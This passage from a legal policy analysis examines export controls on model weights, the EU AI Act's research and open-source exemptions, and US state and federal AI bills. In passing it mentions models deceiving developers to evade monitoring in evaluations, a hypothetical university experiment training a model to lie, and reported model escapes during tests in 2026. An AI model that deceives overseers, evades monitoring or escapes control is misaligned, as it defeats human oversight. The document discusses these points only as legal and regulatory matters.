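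The idea behind the research exclusion comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. Defense officials had been trying to keep unclassified research away from the Soviet Union, and in 1982 their intervention led scientists to withdraw about 100 papers from an engineering conference in San Diego. The directive made it national policy that the products of fundamental research should "remain unrestricted" to the maximum extent possible. If the government needed to control federally funded university research for national security, it was supposed to classify the research.

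The policy forces officials either to classify a project, with all the cost and formality that involves, or to leave it open. They shouldn't invent a vague category in between. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, when pressure to restrict science was strong.

NSDD-189 offers limited protection, though. It makes an exception for statutory restrictions, it covers federally funded research, and any president can revoke it. A researcher who believed an agency had ignored it would have little basis for a lawsuit, because it is an instruction from the President to his own officials.

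### When officials take an exclusion back

The executive branch has already removed one kind of published code from the exclusion. When it moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to Commerce's in 1996, it kept control of encryption source code in electronic form even if the author had published it. A printed book containing the same code remained exempt. This distinction applied to Peter Junger's textbook.

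In January 2000, eight months after Daniel Bernstein's short-lived victory in the Ninth Circuit, the Commerce Department relented and let people post public encryption source code without a license if they notified the government. In 2021 it dropped the notice requirement, except for nonstandard encryption. These changes helped ordinary programmers a great deal, but Commerce made them by regulation and could tighten the rules again.

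When Commerce took over export control of many firearms from the State Department in 2020, it similarly wrote an exception into its definition of published information. Files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver remain under export control even after someone posts them online.

The encryption and gun rules cast some doubt on Mark and Scher's view that no existing agency could restrict open-weight release without a new statute. In both cases, the executive branch singled out a type of file that a computer or machine can run and put it back under export control without asking Congress. An official who wanted to control published weights could describe them the same way.

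The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives Commerce most of its current authority over exports, forbids the department to use the Act on items that the Berman Amendment puts beyond the President's emergency powers. Researchers could therefore argue that a rule against posting model weights is unlawful if weights are "information". But the argument is circular because the Berman Amendment makes an exception for export-controlled material. That exception refers to sections of an older export law that Congress has since repealed, though Treasury's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials*, still excludes items under export control. I know of no court that has decided how these provisions together apply to model weights.

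### The 2025 rule on model weights

Commerce first controlled model weights specifically in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* cited the 2018 export law and the emergency powers act as authority. It created a new category for the weights of advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers don't publish the weights. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, and the rule also covered some weights produced abroad, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*.

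Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* states that the rule did not control open-weight models that were freely available to the public. Commerce had judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being, and it could later revise that judgment.

A closed model was also exempt from control if it had used less computing in training than the most advanced published model, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a company with a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a license under this category, because a foreign buyer could download something at least roughly as good. The comparison is crude, since a newer model can be better despite using less computing, but it did prevent Commerce from restricting weights when a substitute was already public.

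BIS made the rule effective on publication but gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it. On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it. Commerce promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement.

That announcement did not by itself remove the rule from the regulations, because an agency normally has to publish an amendment to remove a rule. I have seen no good evidence that Commerce is enforcing a special control on anyone's weights in late 2026, but a company with a closed model above the threshold would be unwise to rely on the previous year's press release. Other export rules can still apply to closed weights, for instance if a company sends them to a sanctioned buyer or knows they will help a foreign weapons program. Published weights remain outside the regulations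 as long as Commerce keeps its general exclusion for published information.

The strongest protection that open-weight developers have had under export control remained in place when one administration decided to regulate weights and when the next decided not to, because officials in both wanted to keep it. If a future administration came to see open weights as a serious danger, it could immediately start drafting an exception to that protection.

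### Which words held, and who could enforce them

The table compares how quickly people got relief when officials narrowed a protection.

| Dispute | Who wrote the protection | Who challenged the government | Time until relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing foreign manuscripts | Congress | IEEE, then publishers and writers | About six months for IEEE, over fourteen for other publishers, nearly four years for the final settlement |
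| TikTok's app-store ban | Congress | TikTok | Nine days after suing |
| TikTok's November restrictions | Congress | Three users | Six weeks after suing |
| Posting encryption code | Executive branch | Individual researchers | Almost five years from Bernstein's lawsuit to the new rule |

The words "directly or indirectly" were the most effective, because they ruled out the government's otherwise good defense that it was regulating only businesses. Officials had more success disputing the words that described what the clause protected. Although "informational materials" sounds broad, OFAC could still question whether it covered broadcasts or unfinished books, and whether an editor was providing a service. Congress settled the question about broadcasts in 1994 but left the other two open, and OFAC's answers to those applied to researchers for the next decade.

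The clause also worked better against a single order than against a series of letters. TikTok could show a judge the hour at which an order would cut off its access to new users. Journal editors in 2003 had only an unfavorable ruling addressed to someone else and a fear of prosecution, and many gave up on manuscripts. A university AI laboratory would usually be in the editors' position. It might cancel an experiment because its lawyers considered it risky, and it would then have no agency order to challenge.

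Researchers' ability to sue depends partly on a different statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people ask a court to set aside an agency's action if it exceeds the agency's legal authority. The TikTok plaintiffs sued under the Act. The government argued that emergency powers were exempt from this review, and both judges disagreed. But for export control, Congress expressly exempted Commerce's work under the 2018 law from the Act's provisions on judicial review. A researcher could still bring a constitutional claim, as Bernstein and Junger did, or raise the exclusion as a defense after the government brought a case. Someone who only wanted to know in advance whether posting a model was legal would find it much harder to get a court to answer.

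## How does European law exempt AI research, and where does the exemption end?

The European Union's AI Act exempts most AI research until someone releases the result or starts using it for ordinary work. Publishing a paper creates no duties under the Act, and training an experimental model in a laboratory normally doesn't either. The law is unclear when researchers post a model online, because lawyers disagree about whether a free upload counts as placing a product on the market. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects research itself, which American courts have been reluctant to treat as speech.

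The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the Act's core comes from European product safety law. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Putting it into service means supplying it to a user for its first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose.

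The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets heavy duties for high-risk systems, which include those for hiring, education and border control, and for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Few or no duties apply to other systems, so a researcher who doesn't qualify for an exemption may still have no duties under the Act.

### Research before release

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. It covers companies too. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) points out that a developer can rely on it while building a product it plans to sell. The three university researchers who trained a small model to lie could do the training and test their lie detector under this provision alone. They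 would still have to follow other EU law, such as data protection rules.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act describes such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, but it does not define "real-world conditions". Meszaros and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that records sound in a hospital room and sends the audio back to the laboratory, without showing the doctor anything. They think this might count as a real-world test, because the developers are testing the system for diagnosis. If the developers were only testing whether the equipment could handle background noise, the work would probably still be exempt.

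The Act's detailed procedure for real-world tests applies only to high-risk systems. Testing a lie detector on a system that screens job applicants would require a testing plan, official approval and the participants' consent, while testing it on an ordinary shopping chatbot would add few duties.

### What "sole purpose" excludes

Article 2(6) covers systems already in use. It exempts a system or model, and its output, if the developers built it and put it into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. American drafters have since borrowed that phrase.

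Meszaros and colleagues apply this test to several medical examples. A university that builds a system to analyze cancer images and uses it only for laboratory research is exempt, but a hospital that builds a similar system and uses it in routine care is not. A university that buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research isn't exempt either, because the company didn't build it solely for research. The hardest example is a tool for detecting skin cancer whose developers decide halfway through to use it only for research. A literal reading of the Act would probably deny them the exemption, which Meszaros and colleagues consider illogical.

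The purchased system is the most important example for AI safety, since researchers often study models that companies built for customers. The Act still covers such models, as confirmed in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. This places little burden on the researchers, because the company has the provider's duties. If the university group downloaded a commercial model and retrained it to lie, the group could argue that it had developed the new version specifically for research. The Act doesn't settle whether the original model's commercial purpose would matter.

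The Act also doesn't define "scientific research", and some public funders require university researchers to work with a company. Data protection law has a similar exception, and the European Data Protection Board issued guidelines on it in 2026. According to Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026), the board looks for a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independence, an aim to add to society's knowledge, and novelty. A commercial interest doesn't disqualify the work. A court could use these factors to decide what counts as scientific research under the AI Act, but the "sole purpose" condition would still be stricter.

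That condition matters most for companies that use their own models internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act covers such use. He proposes reading Article 2(8) as protecting experiments until employees start using the system. The Act would then apply unless the system serves only scientific research, so a system that runs safety experiments and also writes code for a commercial product would not be exempt.

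### When an upload might count as a product

*Position* (Wernick and Meding, 2026), which first appeared in 2025 as *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, gives the most detailed warning to researchers. Major AI conferences encourage researchers to post their code and models, usually on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Wernick and Meding argue that this can place a system on the market, since the Act covers free supply. Article 2(8) then stops applying. In their view, Article 2(6) doesn't exempt the release either, because it mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. On this reading, a university could use its own model under the exemption but lose the exemption if it released the model for other scientists to check.

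Fines can reach €35 million for prohibited practices and €15 million for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. Wernick and Meding note that these fines can apply to public bodies such as universities.

Their examples show how often ordinary research involves regulated subjects. They include a popular collection of face photographs, a 2021 paper on predicting political views from faces, studies of AI in schools, personnel management and critical infrastructure, and open models such as Bloom and DeepSeek-R1. But neither a collection of photographs nor a paper about hiring software is an AI system, so the examples are better evidence that researchers should check the Act than that they have been breaking it.

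The argument's main weakness is the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the Blue Guide, the EU's official guide to its product rules, whether an activity is commercial depends on the case, including how regularly someone supplies products and with what intentions. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count as commercial. Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial" covers professional activity generally, and that the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities. The second point proves little, because a public authority can become a provider by putting a system into service for its own use, which doesn't require commercial activity.

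A university group that posts one model with one paper looks much more like an occasional supplier than a software company. A corporate laboratory that regularly releases models to attract customers would have a harder time arguing that it is an occasional supplier.

Lawyers can also dispute the narrow reading of Article 2(6). Meszaros and colleagues assume that the exemption covers a system placed on the market solely for research. The wording favors Wernick and Meding's narrow reading, since Article 2(8) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service, while Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service. But Article 2(6) exempts the system itself, and a court could conclude that the system stays exempt when its developers share it with other researchers.

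Wernick and Meding also suggest that uploading a model may not be part of research, based on a dictionary definition of research as systematic investigation. This is unconvincing, because other scientists can't check a result without the materials, and the data protection board treats openness to checking as a mark of genuine research. The recitals also commit the Act to respecting freedom of science, and Kaminski and Selbst call recitals "vitally important" because the EU's top court interprets laws in light of their stated purpose.

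Both research exemptions cover prohibited practices, because they begin with the words "This Regulation does not apply" and the prohibitions are part of the regulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also read the exemptions broadly in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which leave developers free to experiment with manipulative techniques before release. Wernick and Meding go too far in believing that no research exemption covers these practices and that even in-house experiments could therefore be illegal.

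They ask the EU to amend the Act, or issue an authoritative interpretation, to confirm that researchers may publish. Until then, they advise researchers to:

- publish a model without the interface that would turn it into a complete system
- state that they are sharing it only for scientific research and not for any high-risk use
- limit access to research, and make anyone who downloads it agree that other uses change its intended purpose

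This is good advice for models that someone might use in a high-risk area. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the provider's intended purpose determines whether a model falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring. The list doesn't cover a model that its makers intend only as a research subject. Wernick and Meding concede that a disclaimer won't help if the model poses obvious risks, and that their approach works poorly for general-purpose models.

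### Open-source releases

The Act has separate exceptions for open-source releases. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licenses, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules for chatbots and generated content. Developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare the usual technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The documentation exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

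To qualify, a general-purpose model must have public weights and architecture, and its developer can't charge for access. Digital4Planet, summarizing the Commission's guidelines, adds that the license must be permissive, which rules out "non-commercial use only" terms. That conflicts with Wernick and Meding's advice, since a research-only license isn't permissive. Researchers releasing a large general-purpose model would do better with an ordinary open-source license, but research-only terms are probably more useful for a small model that someone could adapt to screen job applicants.

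### What the EU changed in 2026

In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported that people had asked the Commission to clarify the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. The amendments the EU adopted in July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed parts of Article 2 but not its two research exemptions or its open-source exemption.

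The amendments gave researchers more time. The main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028. The amendments also allow real-world testing of more kinds of high-risk products.

Another change makes Wernick and Meding's advice about disclaimers more valuable. If someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must help with documentation and technical access, and under the amendments can be fined for refusing. The duty doesn't apply to a provider who has clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one, so a university could avoid the duty by adding a sentence to the model's description.

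The EU also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026, and cover the release and use of these systems. According to a recital, they should not stop providers from developing a system's technical capabilities. A developer still may not release a system that foreseeably produces such images unless the system has reasonable safeguards. For child sexual abuse material, the regulation allows testing where national law recognizes a defense for it, so the legality of some safety tests will depend on the country.

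### From a paper to a public demonstration

Suppose the university group works in the EU and publishes its project in four steps. A group in California would face similar questions if it supplied the model to people in the EU, because the Act also covers foreign providers.

| Step | Does the Act cover it? | Duties for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | No, a description is neither an AI system nor a model | None |
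| Training code | Probably not, if readers must still train a model with it | None |
| Weights | Possibly, if the upload counts as placing a model on the market | None for a small, specialized model |
| Public demonstration | Probably, since it is a working system that anyone can use | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and mark the output |

The group's duties would most likely begin with the demonstration, because the high-risk rules apply to systems and the weights alone are a model. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The group's model is also too small to count as general-purpose, for which the Commission used a rough threshold of 10^23 computing operations in training in its July 2025 guidelines.

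If the group had instead retrained a large open-weight model, the guidelines would treat the group as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the retraining used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A few hours of work would use far less. This rule is much safer for researchers than Sanders and Casar's bill, under which the original developer's computing might count against them.

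A group of universities that trained a large general-purpose model from scratch could face duties a step earlier. If publishing the weights placed the model on the market, they would need the copyright policy and the training data summary, as well as technical documentation if their license wasn't open-source. They could cite recital 109, which says that people who develop such models for scientific research should not have to comply. This argument is strong, but recitals aren't binding. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act would presume that the model poses systemic risk, and the universities would also have to assess and reduce the risks.

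The demonstration differs because the public would talk to the model. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to design such systems so that users know they are dealing with AI, and to add machine-readable marks to generated content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*. An open-source license doesn't remove these duties. The group should put the notice on the web page itself, because a model trained to lie might tell visitors that it is human. The Act also bans deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and cause significant harm, but this ban would not cover a clearly labeled demonstration of harmless lies.

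The group could argue that the demonstration is itself an experiment and therefore exempt under Article 2(6). That would be believable if the group enrolled volunteers and recorded their reactions according to a research plan, but much less so if the page existed mainly to publicize the paper.

A demonstration intended to screen real job applicants would be high-risk, and few research groups have the staff to meet the requirements that would follow. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that from December 2027 the provider would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, assess whether it complies with the Act, attach the CE mark that European products carry and register it in an EU database.

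### Freedom of the sciences

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that "the arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. The Charter has the same legal force as the EU's treaties, so it limits both the legislators who write the AI Act and the officials who enforce it.

An American researcher who wants constitutional protection for an experiment has to connect it to speech, an argument that failed in the case about breaking digital locks. Under Article 13, the university group could base its claim on the experiment itself, because training a model to lie in order to study it is scientific research whether or not the weights communicate anything.

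In 2020 the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, found that Hungary had violated Article 13 with a law that forced Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest. The Court said that academic freedom includes the freedom to conduct research and spread its results. The case concerned a university's ability to operate, so it doesn't establish how much protection a dangerous experiment would get.

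Despite the absolute wording of Article 13, the EU can limit the right by law if the limit respects the essence of the right and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. A requirement to isolate dangerous models during tests would probably meet these conditions. A ban on all research into deceptive models would be much harder to defend, since the EU would have to explain why isolation wasn't enough. The Charter has no equivalent of the heavy American presumption against prior restraint, so a European court might accept a licensing system for some publications that an American court would reject.

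The Charter ranks above the AI Act, so courts must interpret the Act to fit the Charter where the wording allows. Wernick and Meding answer the objection that Article 13 of the Charter already protects publication by saying that the Act protects science through its own exemptions, but Article 13 can also affect how courts read those exemptions. If a judge could reasonably read "commercial activity" to exclude a university's free upload, Article 13 would be a good reason to do so. It would help less against a clearly worded ban, because the Court of Justice would have to strike down the ban itself.

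National legislation outside the scope of EU law isn't subject to the Charter, though some national constitutions, including Germany's, also protect research. Researchers may also struggle to get an early ruling. Kaminski and Selbst explain that the AI Act gives individuals no right of redress, and that people normally have to raise EU law in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. A university that wanted to know whether it could post a model might therefore have to post it, wait for a regulator to object and then spend years in court.

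## What protection for research do American AI bills and state laws contain?

No major American AI law expressly prohibits regulators from banning AI research or the publication of its results. Two state laws from 2025 come closest. Texas bars its attorney general from seeking civil penalties over an AI system that nobody has deployed, and Montana requires state and local restrictions on private computing to meet a demanding legal test. Neither law binds the federal government.

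The best-known American AI laws protect research mostly by accident. Their drafters were targeting very large companies, or automated decisions about jobs and loans, and most laboratories are not that large and don't make such decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives a trade group's count of 131 AI bills enacted by states in 2025 alone, so a lesser-known state law may protect research deliberately.

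### Definitions that leave research out

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (S 627, 2025) would require companies to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "development, prototyping and research activities" before they are released on the market. This exclusion comes almost word for word from the EU's definition. Senators introduced the bill in March 2025, and it does not appear to have become law.

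The research exclusion applies only to general-purpose models. Most of the bill's duties concern high-risk systems, meaning those that make or strongly influence the important decisions, and the definition of those systems contains no research exclusion. If a university built an experimental system for ranking job applicants in order to study the system's biases, it might owe the public reasonable care as the developer. The university could argue that the duty covers only risks from "intended and contracted uses", and that it intended no real use. That is a good argument, but the university wouldn't need it if the exclusion also covered high-risk systems.

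The bill also lets companies test their own high-risk systems for discrimination without the test counting as discrimination. This protection doesn't cover outside researchers who test somebody else's system.

Colorado once had a much better clause. Its 2024 AI Act, which also dealt with discrimination, included a rule of construction that the act did not restrict anyone's ability to research, test and develop an AI system before releasing or using it. The rule did not cover tests in real-world conditions. Another clause covered public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest. The attorney general could write rules under the act, so these two clauses came close to barring a regulator from interfering with research.

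The provisions of Colorado's 2024 act never took effect and are not current law. Legislators postponed the act, and then Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the replacement drops many safety and testing requirements. A laboratory that makes no decisions about people has nobody to notify under such a law, so it has little to be exempt from.

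Even if the clause had been in force, it would have affected only how officials interpreted that one act, so Colorado could have restricted the same experiments under a different law.

### New York's exemption for universities

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The version legislators passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of large developers to the extent they were doing academic research. Legislators later amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

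An exemption for universities leaves out much of AI safety research. It would not cover the evaluator METR, a company's own safety team, or a researcher who finished a doctorate and continued the same experiments independently. The words "to the extent" also limit the exemption within a university, so it would not cover a model that the university trained to sell.

The exemption has little effect for now, because the act mainly covers models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and few universities could afford even one training run of that size. It would matter more if legislators lowered the threshold or copied the exemption into a law that covers small models.

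### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects research by placing few requirements on researchers. Companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law gives no official the power to refuse permission for a training run or a paper.

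Two of its definitions help people who test models. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as "deploying" it. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer doesn't have to report this as a deception incident if it happened in an evaluation designed to provoke the behavior. Without that exception, the developer might have to report a successful deception test to the state as a safety failure.

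The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for the largest developers, also uses both definitions. The first avoids the problem in Senator Hawley's bill, which would count sending a model to an independent evaluator as deployment. Under either definition, developers would still have had to report the escapes of summer 2026, because they must report losing control of a model during a test.

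SB 53 does not stop another state agency from restricting research under a different law. Its protection lasts only as long as California's legislators keep the duties it imposes narrow.

### Limits on what state officials may do

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, limits government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources privately for lawful purposes. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, which is close to strict scrutiny. The act does not mention AI research.

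The test applies to a training run whether or not a judge considers training speech. If a Montana agency told the university group to stop training its small deceptive model, it would need strong evidence of danger and would have to explain why a lesser restriction, such as keeping the model off the internet, wasn't enough.

The word "lawful" weakens the act. If Montana's legislature made it a crime to train deceptive models, the state would argue that the training no longer had a lawful purpose. A court might reject this argument because accepting it would leave the act with almost no effect, but a later legislature can override an earlier one anyway. The act is more useful against an agency or a city council, since neither can repeal it. A state university might also struggle to show that it was using its computers "privately". The act protects computing, so it would do little for someone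 an agency had ordered not to publish a paper.

Several groups offer state legislators model bills, which have no legal force until a legislature passes them. Of these, the Cicero Institute's *Model State AI Innovation and Child Protection Act* limits regulators most directly. Under it, state agencies could not require anyone to submit source code, models, algorithms or training data for review before using an AI tool, including for noncommercial purposes. They could write AI-specific rules only if the legislature had expressly told them to address a particular harm, and each rule would have to be the least restrictive way to address it. Emergency rules would lapse unless both houses of the legislature ratified them.

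Those limits would stop an agency in a state that adopted the Cicero bill from creating a licensing system for experiments on its own, but the legislature could still order one. The bill does not mention the publication of research, although an agency rule against AI papers would presumably count as a rule about AI and face the same limits.

The Cicero bill explicitly exempts research from only two felonies. One is developing an AI application designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and the other is developing one designed to promote self-harm. Both apply only if the developer intends others to use the application that way or knows they will. The exemptions cover "educational or research institutions conducting bona fide research" with suitable safeguards and oversight. An AI company's safety team might not qualify as a research institution, but it usually wouldn't be liable anyway,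 because a team that builds a harmful model for a test and restricts access to it doesn't intend anyone to harm themselves with it.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has two model bills, one based on Montana's law and an earlier one on AI in general. In the opening statement of purpose of the earlier bill, the *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, the legislature "rejects any attempt" by federal, state or local government to ban the use of AI or significantly curtail its advancement. Nothing in the operative sections carries this out, and a state legislature couldn't stop the federal government from restricting AI anyway.

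ALEC's bill would create a program that gives selected participants relief from some state rules for 12 months, with one possible extension. Applicants must show that their technology may bring consumers substantial benefits. An experiment on lie detection might never produce anything for consumers, so this condition suits a start-up better than a laboratory. Officials could also remove a participant at any time, for any reason.

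### Texas and its free-speech clause

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI for a short list of purposes, such as deliberately encouraging others to commit crimes or harm themselves. Because it covers development, it could in principle apply to a laboratory.

One clause bars courts from reading these rules as imposing any requirement that harms a person's rights, including the right of free speech. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar sentence. For publishing research, the clause mostly repeats the First Amendment, but it lets a judge side with a researcher by reading the act narrowly, without deciding a constitutional question. It wouldn't help much with training a model, which courts may not treat as speech.

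Two plainer provisions offer research more protection because they limit government authority. The attorney general, who enforces the act, may not sue for a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, including one that never leaves the laboratory. The act also sets up an advisory council on AI and bars it from issuing binding rules.

The penalty provision also has gaps. It covers only penalties, so the attorney general might still ask a judge for an injunction. Posting a working system online may also count as deploying it, which would end the protection just when other scientists could check the work.

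### Federal bills that would displace state rules

Congress can also protect developers from state regulation through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under several proposals, the federal government would make the rules for building models before release, and states would keep the power to regulate their use afterward.

The BALANCE AI Act is an early example of a bill that would protect research. *Research-Level Pre-Emption for Artificial Intelligence Models*, a policy brief from Alliance for the Future, presents the proposal as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules on development while letting states punish misuse. The proposal would also treat whatever a person creates with AI as that person's own speech, which would settle by statute part of the dispute between Peter Salib and his critics over AI output. But moving power over research from the states to the federal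 government protects researchers only if the federal government uses that power sparingly.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, used a similar division in a discussion draft released in June 2026. Section 121 of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud, and their rules on what happens after a developer deploys a model.

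The draft defines development to include choosing what to train a model for, training or retraining it, and testing it before deployment. Anyone who retrains an existing model counts as the developer of the new version. For three years, a state law against training deceptive models would therefore have had no effect on the university group's experiment, however small the group was.

The protection ends sooner than the drafters may have intended. Elsewhere, the draft does not count giving a model to outsiders for assessment as deployment. Section 121 defines "deploy" separately, without that exception, and includes making a model available for use or copying. If the university group sent its weights to a second laboratory to check the results, a state could argue that the group had deployed the model and that state rules applied again. Because the definition doesn't mention third parties,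 a company might also deploy a model by letting its own staff use it.

Section 121 probably wouldn't block a state law against publishing a training method, because writing a paper isn't something a developer does to a model. A challenge to such a law would have to rely on the First Amendment. The draft's section headed "Preventing censorship and protecting free speech" only orders a study of how federal officials pressure AI platforms over content.

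The draft would also establish a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation by statute. No government, including the federal government, could use information that a laboratory gave the center to regulate the activity described in that information. A laboratory could then report an alarming result without giving regulators evidence to shut it down. The list of protected organizations includes companies and nonprofits but mentions public bodies only as members of a consortium, so a state university acting alone might not be protected.

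### What happened to the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan broke up the 269-page draft because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In July, the House Science Committee passed eleven bills made from the draft. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on July 23.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors replaced the ban on state development rules with a narrower one, which would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the sponsors were targeting California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

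The change is bad for researchers who fear a state ban. The auditing category includes any requirement to get approval before training a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. A state therefore probably couldn't make the university group apply for a permit. But a law that banned the training outright wouldn't require any disclosure, audit or report, so the state might be free to pass it. I doubt the sponsors wanted to block a permit requirement and allow a ban, but their wording can be read that way.

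On November 19, Trahan proposed turning the clause into "floor preemption", meaning that state laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force. As of late November, she had not released the full text. "Protective" presumably means protective of the public, and a state could describe a ban on dangerous experiments that way. Floor preemption would then leave researchers as exposed to state bans as they are today.

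No form of preemption has become law so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to achieve some of the same effect through Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore preempted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

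The White House has also lobbied against individual state bills. In February it told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required safety plans from the largest developers, and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing the three-year freeze in the June draft. He told a panel on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

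The FRONTIER Act is still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If it lapses in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. The new majority's plans for AI are still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### A strong agency with limits on it

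None of these state laws or preemption clauses would stop a federal AI agency from banning an experiment. To prevent such a ban, Congress would have to limit the agency's power in the statute that grants it.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, wrote model bills in 2024 and 2025 that tried to combine a strong licensing agency with limits on it. Congress has enacted neither. The *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) proposed permits for advanced AI, monitoring of AI hardware, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The Center's introduction to the bill does not list protection for research or publication among its key policies, though this, like Sanders and Casar's summaries, is only weak evidence about the full text. Researchers would still need a license from an agency that only had to meet deadlines and allow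 appeals, because only a limit on its authority would remove that requirement.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. This would restrict research as well as deployment, because the Secretary could stop a training run.

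The bill puts procedural limits on this power. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. However, courts generally can't review a provisional order until the final one replaces it. They can hear a claim that Section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but the wording may not cover a claim that a particular order violates the developer's free speech. Anyone who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

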